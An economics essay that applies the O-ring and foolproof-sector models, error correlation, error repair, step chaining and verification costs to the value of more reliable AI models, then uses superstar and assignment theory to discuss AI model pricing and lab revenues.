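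A long Lean proof is also O-ring work, because one invalid step breaks it. To have an even chance of writing a million steps correctly on the first attempt, a model would have to average no more than one mistake in about 1.4 million steps. Models don't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can rewrite them.

The same method would make the heat-pump report more reliable. If the old model could detect each failed step and redo it once, its reliability per step would rise from 95% to 99.75%, and 90% of reports would come out right, with about two extra steps per report. Redoing the whole report once at the end if it was wrong would take up to 40 extra steps, and only 24% of reports would come out right. *AgentRewind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by letting them return to an earlier checkpoint when they get stuck, which raised success on long tasks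 with several models. Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean, though, and checking 40 steps by hand may cost more than doing them. Demirer and colleagues model that trade-off, which determines how much of a job a firm hands over at once.

### When mediocre work adds up

Some work has no step where a single mistake ruins everything. Garett Jones (2013), in *The O-ring sector and the Foolproof sector*, calls this the foolproof sector and includes gardening, cleaning and basic accounting in it. Two mediocre gardeners, for example, can do as much as one excellent one. In the O-ring sector, which includes making microchips, no number of mediocre workers can replace an excellent one. Collins (2013), in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, explains that low skill in the foolproof sector makes production less efficient but doesn't necessarily destroy the product.

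In the foolproof sector, workers' skills are added together instead of multiplied. The total amount of "effective labour" is the number of workers at each skill level times their skill, summed across all levels, so ten workers with a skill of 0.5 provide as much as five with a skill of 1. Garett Jones calculates that workers with a skill of 0.9 produce 81% as much as perfect workers in a two-step O-ring process (0.9 × 0.9), but 90% as much in the foolproof sector.

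He built the model to explain why differences in measured skill seem to affect individuals' pay only a little but countries' output a great deal. Skilled people can work in either the O-ring sector or the foolproof sector, so they must earn the same in both. Less skilled people take foolproof jobs and earn only slightly less. A country whose best workers are slightly less skilled loses much more, because its O-ring output falls steeply. He admits that perfect substitution between skill levels is an extreme assumption. He cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution may be about five, which is high but far below the infinite value that perfect substitution implies.

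Foolproof work for AI might be tagging 100,000 holiday photographs. The old model tags 95,000 correctly and the new one 99,000, so output rises by about 4%, compared with a fivefold rise in good heat-pump reports. A cheaper model can easily be the better choice for this work. There is also a limit to what the new model's extra accuracy is worth, because the firm could get the extra 4,000 correct tags by processing about 4,200 more photographs with the old model, if it has them and doesn't mind which ones are tagged correctly.

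Mistakes can still be expensive in foolproof work. If each correct answer to a customer earns $1 and each wrong one costs $10, the old model earns $45 per hundred answers and the new one $89. The value nearly doubles, but returns are linear, since each additional percentage point of accuracy adds $11 per hundred answers. Foolproof work can also run out. A town has a limited number of lawns to mow, for example, and Garett Jones assumes diminishing returns to effective labour in this kind of work.

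### Errors that come in clusters

Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes often bunch together, which affects long chains and repeated attempts in opposite ways.

Suppose that half of all heat-pump reports cover countries with good statistics, where the old model gets 99% of steps right, and half cover countries with poor ones, where it gets 91%. The average is still 95%, but 35% of reports come out right, compared with 13% if every step had the same 95% chance, because the mistakes are concentrated in reports that would have failed anyway. A second attempt raises the share of correct reports to 47%, less than the 57% expected if attempts were independent, because most failures are in the countries with poor statistics, where a second try usually fails too.

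The same thing happens with the tasks METR studied. An agent always passed about a third of them and always failed another third. If each attempt at the rest has an independent 50% chance of success, the agent will pass 65% of all the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 94% if every task had that 50% chance. More attempts can't raise the share above two thirds.

Using several different models helps less than one might hope. For averages, the standard measure is the effective sample size,

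k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unknown quantities. Answers from different models had errors correlated at 0.591, so 30 of them carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Adding more would never get the total above 1.7.

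*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar for multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the gap roughly indicates how much a cheap and reliable check would be worth.

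Checking a model's work with a model from another developer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. However, the small models in the estimation study showed no clear family effect. If more accurate models do make more similar mistakes, models in each new generation will be less useful for checking one another.

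Checkers have correlated errors too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a program that marked a small model's answers to mathematical questions. The program tended to misjudge all eight attempts at a question together, mostly where the answer had a complicated form such as a fraction, so its eight verdicts carried as much information as 1.7 independent ones. To guard against correlated errors, the Lean community uses several independently written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in newly found bugs in such checkers in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

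### Errors that get repaired, or do little damage

Agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If a model repairs a share r of its mistakes in time, its effective reliability per step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

Repairing half the mistakes raises the old model's effective success rate per step to 97.5%, and the new model's to 99.5%.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Good reports, old model (95%) | Good reports, new model (99%) | New model's output relative to the old |
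|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 67% | 5.2 times |
| A fifth | 20% | 73% | 3.7 times |
| A third | 26% | 77% | 3.0 times |
| Half | 36% | 82% | 2.3 times |
| Nine tenths | 82% | 96% | 1.2 times |

Fixing half the mistakes in a 40-step task has almost the same effect as shortening the task to 20 steps. It makes both models more useful and the difference between them less important.

Current evidence points to the upper half of the table. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 201 mistakes that agents made on web tasks and found that the agents repaired 66 (33%) without help. Repairs typically took three steps, though the longest took 48. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 19% of its wrong steps. It corrected all its mistakes in only 14% of the runs where it made any.

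Visible mistakes are easier to repair. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when nothing prompted them, and after hundreds of actions they tended to leave out small finishing steps. In the heat-pump report, a web page that fails to load is an explicit error, but nothing prompts the agent to fix a figure in the wrong currency, because the table still looks fine.

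*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that telling a model to review its own work without outside feedback does not reliably improve its reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also describes a comparison of older models in which GPT-3.5, at 66% accuracy, corrected 27% of its own errors, while the strongest model, at 94%, corrected only 17%. The stronger model's remaining errors were probably harder, so a new model may not repair the same share of its errors as its predecessor. If the old model repairs half and the new one a fifth, success on the whole task rises from 36% to 73%, a doubling instead of a fivefold rise.

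Models can also make more mistakes when they see their own earlier errors, as Sinha and colleagues found. In strict O-ring work this doesn't change the result, because the first unrepaired mistake has already ruined the product. It matters when repair is possible, since the agent may have several faults to find instead of one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. Once a mistake has contaminated the run, each further step may bring a repair or a final failure. If the two are equally likely, about half of all mistakes get repaired over a long run. Survival then depends mainly on the repair rate, so an update that only makes an agent better at noticing its mistakes can be worth as much as one that makes it more accurate.

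Finally, many mistakes do only partial damage. Kremer mentions slightly imperfect garments, which sell at half price. If each mistake in the heat-pump report takes a tenth off its remaining value, the old model's reports retain 82% of full value on average and the new model's retain 96%. These figures match the table's last row because a mistake that takes off a tenth of the value reduces the average value by as much as one that would ruin the report but gets repaired nine times out of ten.

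Kremer did not think that every industry had steep returns to quality, and he left it as an empirical question which ones do. His result that good workers end up working with other good workers requires only that better work at one step makes better work at another more valuable. That can be true even when a 1% improvement at every step raises output by less than 1%.

### Questions for choosing a rule

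These questions are best asked about each kind of step, because one job can contain several.

1. If this step is wrong and nobody notices, is the product worthless or just worse? Multiply the reliabilities of steps whose failure makes it worthless. Where it is just worse, subtract the average damage.
2. Would twice as much mediocre output do instead? If so, the work is foolproof and quality is worth little more than quantity.
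3. Can the model try again without doing harm, and can somebody recognise a success cheaply? The repeated-attempts formula needs both.
4. Do failures keep falling on the same cases? If they do, expect little from retries or from a vote among models.
5. What would bring a mistake to light before the work goes out? An error message or a failed test makes repair likely. A plausible wrong number does not.

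Suppose that ten steps in the heat-pump report copy or convert figures, and any mistake in them makes the report worthless. Another ten look for sources, and the model can detect a failed search and try up to three times. The remaining twenty write paragraphs, where each mistake reduces the report's value by 2%. The old model's reports are then worth 59% of full value on average, and the new model's 90%. That makes the new model about one and a half times as good, rather than five times. Nearly all of the difference comes from the ten steps that handle figures, so a small program that checks the currency conversions might be a better purchase than the new model.

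A firm that already uses AI can skip some of this sorting by comparing step reliability with the share of finished work that is acceptable. If 95% of steps and 45% of reports are good, a report is as likely to succeed as a task with about 16 steps (ln 0.45 / ln 0.95) that must all succeed, however many steps the report actually has. If a new model gets 99% of steps right, about 86% of reports should be good. If far fewer are good in a trial batch, the new model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to repair than the old model's, or do more damage.

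## When better AI changes who does what

A firm that uses AI has to decide how often a person should check the work. Frequent checks limit how much work is wasted when a step goes wrong, but each check takes somebody's time. As models become more reliable, the firm can give them longer stretches of work between checks. These stretches lengthen in jumps, and a further improvement in the model saves more money just after a jump than just before it.

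### Chains of steps

Demirer and colleagues describe a firm whose product requires a fixed sequence of steps, each of which can be done in three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the result unchecked to the next step. Somebody has to check eventually, so automated steps occur only in runs that end with an augmented step, which the paper calls chains.

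The chance that AI gets a step right is

q = α^d

where α is the general quality of the AI, between zero and one, and d is the difficulty of the step for AI. At α = 0.9, AI gets a step of difficulty 1 right 90% of the time and a step of difficulty 11 right 31% of the time. The probabilities in a chain multiply, as in Kremer's formula, so the difficulties add up. A chain of those two steps has a difficulty of 12 and succeeds 28% of the time.

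If the person finds a fault, the AI repeats the whole chain until an attempt passes. A chain that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. In general, the expected cost of a chain is

cost = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the result of the last step. The AI's own running cost counts as zero.

The formula assumes that t doesn't depend on the chain's length. Adding a step makes failure more likely but adds no checking. Giving that step to a person breaks the chain, and the firm may then need another check.

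### Why AI may get a step that people do better

A simple way to divide the work is to give each step to whoever does it more cheaply, which economists call following comparative advantage. Demirer and colleagues use a three-step example to show how badly this can go wrong.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, checked on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
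| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total cost of 35.4. Chaining all three with AI costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6, even though AI fails the second step 70% of the time and the chain needs about four attempts. Chaining only the second and third steps would bring the total to 39.8, more than with no chain. The second step therefore goes to AI only because it connects the expensive first step to the final check.

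The example depends a lot on how quick the last check is. Checking the first step on its own takes 25 units of time, but in the chain, a final check that takes 4 units has to reveal any mistake in that step. Some work is like this, such as programming, where a person can run a finished program against tests without reading every line. The chain takes less than 35.4 units as long as the final check takes less than about 9. If the person had to do all three separate checks on every attempt, the chain would take about 127 units.

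The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm does all four by hand, at a cost of 28. If the two good steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the cost falls to 24.2. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, but a tutor does the same things between a student's questions and so can hand over less at once.

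### Why returns fall and then jump

The second and third steps from the table show what better AI is worth as its quality, α, varies. The harder step has a difficulty of 11 and the easier one a difficulty of 1. Below α = 0.5, the firm does both by hand, at a cost of 14. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it has AI do the easier step and checks the result, at a cost of 6 + 4/α. Above about 0.92, it has AI do both steps in a chain, at a cost of 4/α^12. The two values of α at which the cheapest arrangement changes are called reorganisation thresholds.

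Below the first threshold, better AI saves no time. Just above it, raising α by 0.01 saves about 0.16 units of time. That saving shrinks to 0.05 as α approaches 0.92, jumps to 1.34 when the firm starts chaining, and then falls to 0.48 as the AI nears perfection.

Between thresholds, better AI only reduces the number of repeated attempts, so returns diminish as fewer remain. Raising a chain's success rate from 50% to 60% cuts the average number of attempts from 2 to 1.67, but going from 80% to 90% cuts it only from 1.25 to 1.11.

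At the threshold where a new arrangement overtakes an old one, the two cost the same. The new one can become cheaper beyond that point only if its cost falls faster as AI improves, so each further improvement must save more than it did before the threshold. Total cost starts to fall more steeply there, but it doesn't drop suddenly.

### Three ways to write the heat-pump report

The heat-pump report has 40 equally hard steps. Writing it by hand costs $300, and each time the analyst checks AI's work costs $50. Suppose the firm can have the analyst write the report by hand, have AI write it in two halves of 20 steps with a check after each, or have AI write it in one run with a check at the end. If p is the step reliability, the two halves cost 2 × $50 / p^20 in total, and the single run costs $50 / p^40.

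| Step reliability | By hand | Two checked halves | One checked run | Saving from the last percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | **$300** | $345 | $594 | $0 |
| 95% | $300 | **$279** | $389 | $21 |
| 96% | $300 | **$226** | $256 | $53 |
| 97% | $300 | $184 | **$169** | $57 |
| 98% | $300 | $150 | **$112** | $57 |
| 99% | $300 | $122 | **$75** | $37 |

Bold figures mark the cheapest arrangement. Two halves cost the same as writing by hand when 100/p^20 = 300, so p^20 is one third and p is about 94.7%. The single run costs the same as two halves when 50/p^40 = 100/p^20, so p^20 is one half and p is about 96.6%. Cutting the report into three or more equal pieces is never cheapest at these prices, because the extra checks cost more than the repeated work they save.

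The table's rows are too far apart to show the jumps clearly. Just above 94.7%, savings grow at a rate of $63 per percentage point. The rate falls to $41 by 96.6%, then doubles to $83 when the firm drops the middle check. At 99% it is down to $30.

A firm that tests each new model on this report could see step reliability rise from 80% to 94% without saving anything. When it switches to AI at 94.7%, it still pays the analyst $300, but only for checking the report instead of writing it.

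Replacing the old model (95%) with the new one (99%) saves $204 a report. If the firm kept the check in the middle, it would save only $157, so about a quarter of the gain depends on reorganising the work. The full saving also assumes that attempts are independent, but they were not in METR's repeated trials of the same tasks. If the analyst takes over after a single failed run, the new model's cost is $149 instead of $75.

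In other models, people move to AI less abruptly. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) assumes that a worker has limited time to divide between working and supervising AI. In its model, the worker starts using AI for part of the job at one level of capability and uses it for everything at a higher level. Firms also differ in their wages, checks and reports, so they reach their thresholds at different times. A company that sells AI to thousands of firms may see demand grow smoothly even if each one switches suddenly.

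### Whether AI use comes in chains

If firms do avoid some checks by chaining AI steps, AI use should cluster in neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues looked for this in O*NET, a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They combined it with ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order they are done, so they asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

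AI-executed steps clustered only slightly. Runs of them averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than the researchers got by shuffling the data at random, but most runs were still only one step long. In the occupations, people were also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one next to it, after allowing for the type of occupation or activity. Using AI for a task two places away made no detectable difference.

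An obvious weakness is that GPT-5-mini generated the order of tasks in the occupations. Ten differently worded prompts led to the same conclusions, though, and the method largely recovered the order of processes for which the true order was known. One result does depend on the data. In the business processes, people used AI less where the suitable steps were scattered, even if the share of suitable steps was the same. In the occupations, the October 2026 version of the paper finds no clear effect, although Demirer and colleagues had reported one in February. They attribute the difference between the two datasets to the better record of the order in the business data. That is plausible, but the researchers had to borrow the AI label for each business step from the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of steps received a label showing AI use.

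Demirer and his co-authors present all these results as associations. The results are consistent with chaining but are only weak evidence for it. Neighbouring tasks may simply resemble each other. Someone who uses AI to draft a letter and then to edit it may well read the draft in between, and the data don't show whether anyone skipped a check.

### Time freed for the rest of the job

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms adopt automation in jumps, but in their model the benefit comes from freeing the worker's time instead of saving checks. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the value of the output is the product of the tasks' qualities. In aleximas's description of the model, each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it. If machines take over k tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others, and their quality rises by a factor of n/(n − k).

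Let m be the quality of the worker's tasks before automation and θ the quality of the machine's. Output rises if

θ/m > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

If one task out of five is automated, the right-hand side is 0.41, so output can rise even if the machine does that task less than half as well as the worker did. This is probably too optimistic for most jobs, because quality rarely keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. For example, an analyst who has twice as long to proofread a report won't make it twice as good.

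The same arithmetic explains why firms may automate several tasks together. Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker's output is worth 1, and a machine can do any of the tasks twice as well as the worker. Automating one task raises output to 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, a gain of 3.5. Automating two raises it to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, a gain of 11. If each machine costs 5, automating one task loses money but automating two makes a profit, so a firm that considered each task separately would automate none of them.

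Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) gives another reason for such jumps. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. When machines can do only a few of the tasks in a closely related group, workers may keep doing those tasks to stay good at the rest, so output hardly changes. Automating the rest raises output more, because workers no longer need the practice.

These results undermine exposure indexes, a popular way of predicting what AI will do to jobs. An exposure index scores an occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when those tasks depend on one another, the index overstates how many workers AI will displace, because the tasks left to workers become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. Whether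 the firm then needs fewer lawyers depends partly on how many more clients a better or cheaper service attracts.

An exposure index can also understate the risk to a job. aleximas compares a management consultant, who has seven or eight different tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. The consultant has the higher exposure score. But a company that automates driving saves the driver's entire wage, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for the automation.

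Over a longer period, firms can redesign jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, including those not in use at a given moment. A university pays a professor's wage for the minutes spent wiping the board, because bringing in a lower-paid worker mid-lecture would cost more. AI could make jobs broader by reducing the skills needed for each task, or narrower by making it easier to hand work from one person to another. Their model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

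### When checks cost more or miss errors

As long as a person checks every report, each report costs at least as much as one check. For the heat-pump report, that is $50, a sixth of the cost of doing it by hand. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses review times from GDPval, the test by Patwardhan and colleagues, to calculate that GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster if experts reviewed everything, however good its answers were.

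Longer chains may also take longer to check. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that chaining still saves money if the extra checking for each added step costs less than doing that step separately. But the thresholds move. If a check of the heat-pump report costs $30 plus 50 cents for each step, a full check still costs $50 but a half costs $40, and a single run becomes cheaper than two halves at 97.7% reliability instead of 96.6%. If checking half a report costs exactly half as much, the single run never becomes cheaper. So the second threshold exists only because part of the cost of a check is fixed, such as the time the analyst needs to get back into the subject.

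When checking AI's work costs less, firms can use less reliable models. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI on six kinds of document work common in financial firms. A person had to review everything when the AI gave no indication of its confidence, but when it cited its sources and stated its confidence in each item, a person could review 49% of the items and keep the remaining errors below 1% in 17 of 20 setups. If a similar method cut the price of a check on the heat-pump report to $25, AI would become worth using at about 90% reliability, with the report split into four pieces.

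The report has so far assumed that every check catches every fault. Lijo instead treats checking as a search in which each extra minute of looking adds less to the chance of finding a fault. In one example, a fault that is present takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and wastes ten hours if nobody finds it. A person who weighs these times correctly stops looking when the chance of a remaining fault is about 0.85%. A better model lets the person stop sooner, but about as many faults get through. Accuracy improves only when the model's own error rate is below 0.85%, and by then checking is no longer worth the time.

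People may misjudge the model's error rate, and so may AI reviewers. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short drafts containing nine figures from company accounts. The instructions gave the price of looking up a figure and of missing a mistake. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it almost always checked either all nine figures or none, the kind of sudden switch these models predict. In another trial, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every mistake when it had the true rate, but 22.5% of the finished drafts contained one when the instructions put the rate at 3%. These trials tested one AI model following explicit prices, so they are weak evidence of how people behave.

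Even a well-informed worker may check too little, because the employer bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with an example in which the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The employer also gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it. The worker would rather hand the task to AI unchecked than do it by hand if avoiding the effort is worth more than 1.4 to the worker. The employer would agree only if it were worth more than about 8.7 to the worker.

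### A break-even rule

An undetected fault can cost far more than the report itself, for instance if a client builds a factory because of a wrong sales figure. The comparison with writing the report by hand has to include that loss.

Let P be the chance that an AI attempt is good, c the cost of a check, and s the share of bad attempts that the check catches. Assume that the analyst never rejects a good report. The chance that an attempt passes is A = 1 − s(1 − P), and the share of accepted reports that are bad is b = (1 − s)(1 − P)/A. If H is the cost of writing by hand, h the share of handwritten reports with an undetected fault, and L the loss from such a fault, AI is worth using when

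c/A + bL < H + hL

If AI lets through more faults than writing by hand does, the rule becomes

L < (H − c/A) / (b − h)

The right-hand side is the money saved on each report divided by the extra faults per report. Lijo uses the same ratio with minutes instead of money. If AI saves 18 minutes on a task and lets through three extra faults in every hundred tasks, it is worth using only if fixing a fault takes less than 600 minutes.

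Suppose the analyst's check catches 90% of bad reports and handwritten reports have no faults. If the new model writes each report in a single run, accepted reports cost $71 each and 4.7% are bad. AI is then worth using if an undetected fault costs less than about $4,850. If the old model writes each report in two halves and the analyst checks each half, reports cost $237 each and 28% have a fault in at least one half. AI is then worth using only if an undetected fault costs less than about $226, which is less than the cost of writing the report by hand.

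Missed faults can also make AI look cheaper than it is to a firm that records only its spending. A single run by the old model costs $389 with a perfect check. If the check misses a tenth of bad reports, the cost falls to $232 because some bad reports pass instead of being redone, but about 40% of the accepted reports are then bad.

The rule also gives another reorganisation threshold, the point at which a firm should stop checking. Without a check, the expected loss on a run is (1 − P) × L. If an undetected fault costs $100, the new model's reports are already not worth checking, because the expected loss is $33 and a checked report costs about $75. If a fault costs $10,000, a $50 check pays until only about one report in 200 is bad, which requires a step reliability of about 99.987%. To show with 95% confidence that a model is that good, the firm would first have to check about 600 reports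 and find no faults.

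## Markets that pay heavily for being slightly better

Replacing the old model with the new one saves a firm $204 on each heat-pump report. The new model's seller might collect nearly all of that saving or none of it, depending on how good the next-best model is and how many customers each seller can serve. Economists developed the main tools for this problem while studying why some people earn so much more than rivals who are almost as good.

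### Rosen's theory of superstars

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen noticed that the best comedians and classical musicians earn far more than those just below them, though most of the audience can barely tell their performances apart. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) describes the two conditions Rosen used to explain this.

Some markets pay heavily for slightly better talent, for two reasons. The first is that weaker talent is a poor substitute for better talent. Several mediocre singers don't add up to one great performance. The second is that one seller can serve many buyers at little extra cost. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people ever heard was the best in their town. Recordings let people around the world hear Enrico Caruso.

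To earn a very large income, a seller must be both hard to replace and able to serve many customers. A brilliant surgeon is hard to replace but can treat only a few patients a day. A printer of bus timetables can serve millions but is easy to replace, because other printers can do the same job. When a seller meets both conditions, a small edge in quality can win a very large market. Earnings then become convex in quality, meaning that each further improvement adds more to earnings than the last.

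Sellers don't need a monopoly for this to happen. Clement also describes a theory by the economists Boldrin and Levine, in which cheaper copying at first raises all performers' earnings because the market grows. As copying gets cheaper still, the weakest performers leave, and eventually the best one serves everybody.

### Why the best managers run the largest firms

A chief executive can run only one large company, so cheap copying can't explain executive pay. Assignment models explain it by the size of what the executive controls. Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides, presents a version by the economist Marko Terviö in which a manager and a firm together produce

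Y = a × b

where a is the manager's ability and b is the size of the firm. Suppose two managers have abilities of 1.1 and 1.0, and two firms have sizes of 1,000 and 100. If the better manager runs the larger firm, total output is 1,100 + 100 = 1,200. If they swap, it is only 1,000 + 110 = 1,110. The best manager therefore goes to the largest firm, the next best to the next largest, and so on.

In equilibrium, no firm wants to exchange its manager for another at the going rate of pay. A firm of size b would gain b × Δa by hiring a manager whose ability is greater by Δa, so competition raises the better manager's pay by that amount. When there are many managers and the gaps between neighbours are tiny, this becomes

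slope of pay = size of firm × talent gap, or w′ = b × a′

A manager's pay is the lowest-ranked manager's pay plus all the steps in pay between them. Even if every step in talent were the same size, the steps in pay would grow toward the top, because higher-ranked managers run larger firms. A difference in ability that raises a firm's value by 0.01% is worth $100,000 to a firm worth $1 billion and $10 million to one worth $100 billion.

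The top manager's pay also depends on how good the lower-ranked managers are. If the second-best manager nearly catches up, the top manager earns less despite being as good as before.

### A talent gap of 0.016%

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, put numbers into this model. They found that the nth largest American company is worth roughly 1/n as much as the largest, among large companies. They couldn't observe managers' talent directly, so they used the statistics of extreme values, which predict how the gaps between the best members of a large group should shrink towards the top. Combining the company sizes and predicted talent gaps with data on pay, they found that the nth-ranked executive's pay should be proportional to n^(−1/3). The top executive then earns 250^(1/3), or 6.3, times as much as the 250th.

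The difference in talent behind this pay gap is tiny. In 2004 the median executive among the 500 best paid earned $8.34 million, and the 250th-largest firm was worth about $25 billion. In the model, hiring the economy's best executive for a year at no extra pay would raise that firm's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But the top executive would earn roughly $52 million, so the firm would lose money by switching.

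Gabaix and Landier also give an argument that needs fewer assumptions. If a firm worth $25 billion won't pay an extra $25 million for a better executive, its board must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to the firm's value.

Both arguments rely on estimates of talent inferred from pay. They show that tiny differences in ability could justify enormous differences in pay, provided boards choose sensibly. Gabaix and Landier use "talent" to mean the ability that the market can infer from an executive's record, and they expect true ability to vary more.

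The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, among others, argue instead that executives have power over the boards that set their pay. On this view, managers take as much as they can without provoking outrage, and stock options help to disguise it. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this would mean the average American chief executive "steals" about 80% of his pay. They also point out that executive pay and the market value of large American firms both rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003. But their basic model doesn't fit the years from 1936 to 1970, when pay hardly changed, or Japan in the 1980s, where company values soared and there is no evidence that pay kept up.

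The two views are also hard to separate, because a few weak boards could raise pay even at well-run companies. In the model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay twice as much as similar firms, the pay of all chief executives doubles, whereas if a tenth decide to pay half as much, it falls by only 9%. Like high executive pay, a high price for an AI model shows what buyers believe it is worth, and they may be wrong.

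### Television and the incomes of entertainers

*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) tests Rosen's theory without measuring talent. Before television, successful American entertainers typically played to a few hundred people at a time. Early television stations had to film their shows near the antenna, so when a station opened, only local performers gained an audience at least ten times as large.

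Koenig compared areas of the US as television stations opened under a government plan. A new station doubled the share of local entertainers whose incomes reached the top 1% of American wages. The share with slightly lower incomes rose by less. There were fewer mid-paid jobs, and the number of working entertainers fell by about 13%.

Two later events make it more likely that television was the cause. In 1948 the regulator discovered a mistake in its model of signal interference and froze new licences for four years. Areas that narrowly missed getting a station because of the freeze showed no such changes. Then videotape arrived in 1956, which let stations broadcast shows recorded elsewhere, and the local effect disappeared.

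This is good evidence that wider reach increases inequality among people whose talent has not changed, but it doesn't show how much more someone would earn by being slightly more talented.

### When the better seller earns little

Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, reports an objection from the economist Moshe Adler. Suppose two sellers of similar quality can each serve the whole market. The weaker one will cut its price almost to its average cost before giving up, so the better one can charge only slightly more. It may win every customer and still make hardly any profit. Top executives don't face this kind of competition because the second-best manager can't hold two full-time jobs.

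In Perri's own model, serving more customers gets steadily more expensive, so no seller takes the whole market. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the square of quality, so a performer who is five times as good as the rest earns 25 times as much. In one of his examples, 6.25% of performers earn 62.5% of the revenue, close to the 62% of American concert revenue that the top 5% of artists earned in 1982. But a performer who is only 5% better than the rest earns about 10% more.

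The heat-pump report shows how much the competing model matters. The new model gets 99% of steps right and cuts the cost of a report from $300 to $75, so it creates $225 of value per report compared with writing by hand. Suppose the best alternative model is available at its running cost, which is close to zero.

| Best alternative | Most the new model's seller can charge per report | Saving the buyer keeps |
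|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | $225 | $0 |
| A model with 95% step reliability | $204 | $21 |
| A model with 98% step reliability | $37 | $188 |
| A model with 99% step reliability | $0 | $225 |

The new model is equally good in every row. When its closest rival improves from 95% to 98%, the most that the new model's seller can charge falls by more than four fifths, and the buyer gains the same amount without switching to the rival.

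### Whether AI models are superstars

AI models meet Rosen's conditions at least in part. A company can copy a trained model to another server for almost nothing and sell it around the world. In O-ring work, a weaker model is also a poor substitute, because ten failed reports can't replace a good one. As with executives, the value of a small improvement grows with the stakes. A model that raises the return on an investment by 0.1 percentage points adds $10 to a $10,000 investment and $1 million to a $1 billion investment.

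Revenue is growing as fast as one might expect in a superstar market. According to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's share rose from about 30% to about 62%. By the end of October, its run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

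Anthropic did not take the whole market. OpenAI's run rate also roughly doubled while Anthropic was overtaking it, from about $21 billion to more than $40 billion, so most of Anthropic's growth must have come from new spending. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's own filing that growth may slow sharply.

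Overall capability doesn't explain the difference in revenue either. In November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave the two companies' best models the same score and the same top price. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) had put it at $50 billion in October. The lower figure fits better with the $40 billion in August, and would mean that Anthropic earned about 60% more with an equally capable model. Its strength in software engineering may be one reason. Better products, sales teams or access to chips could be others, and the revenue totals don't show which of these mattered.

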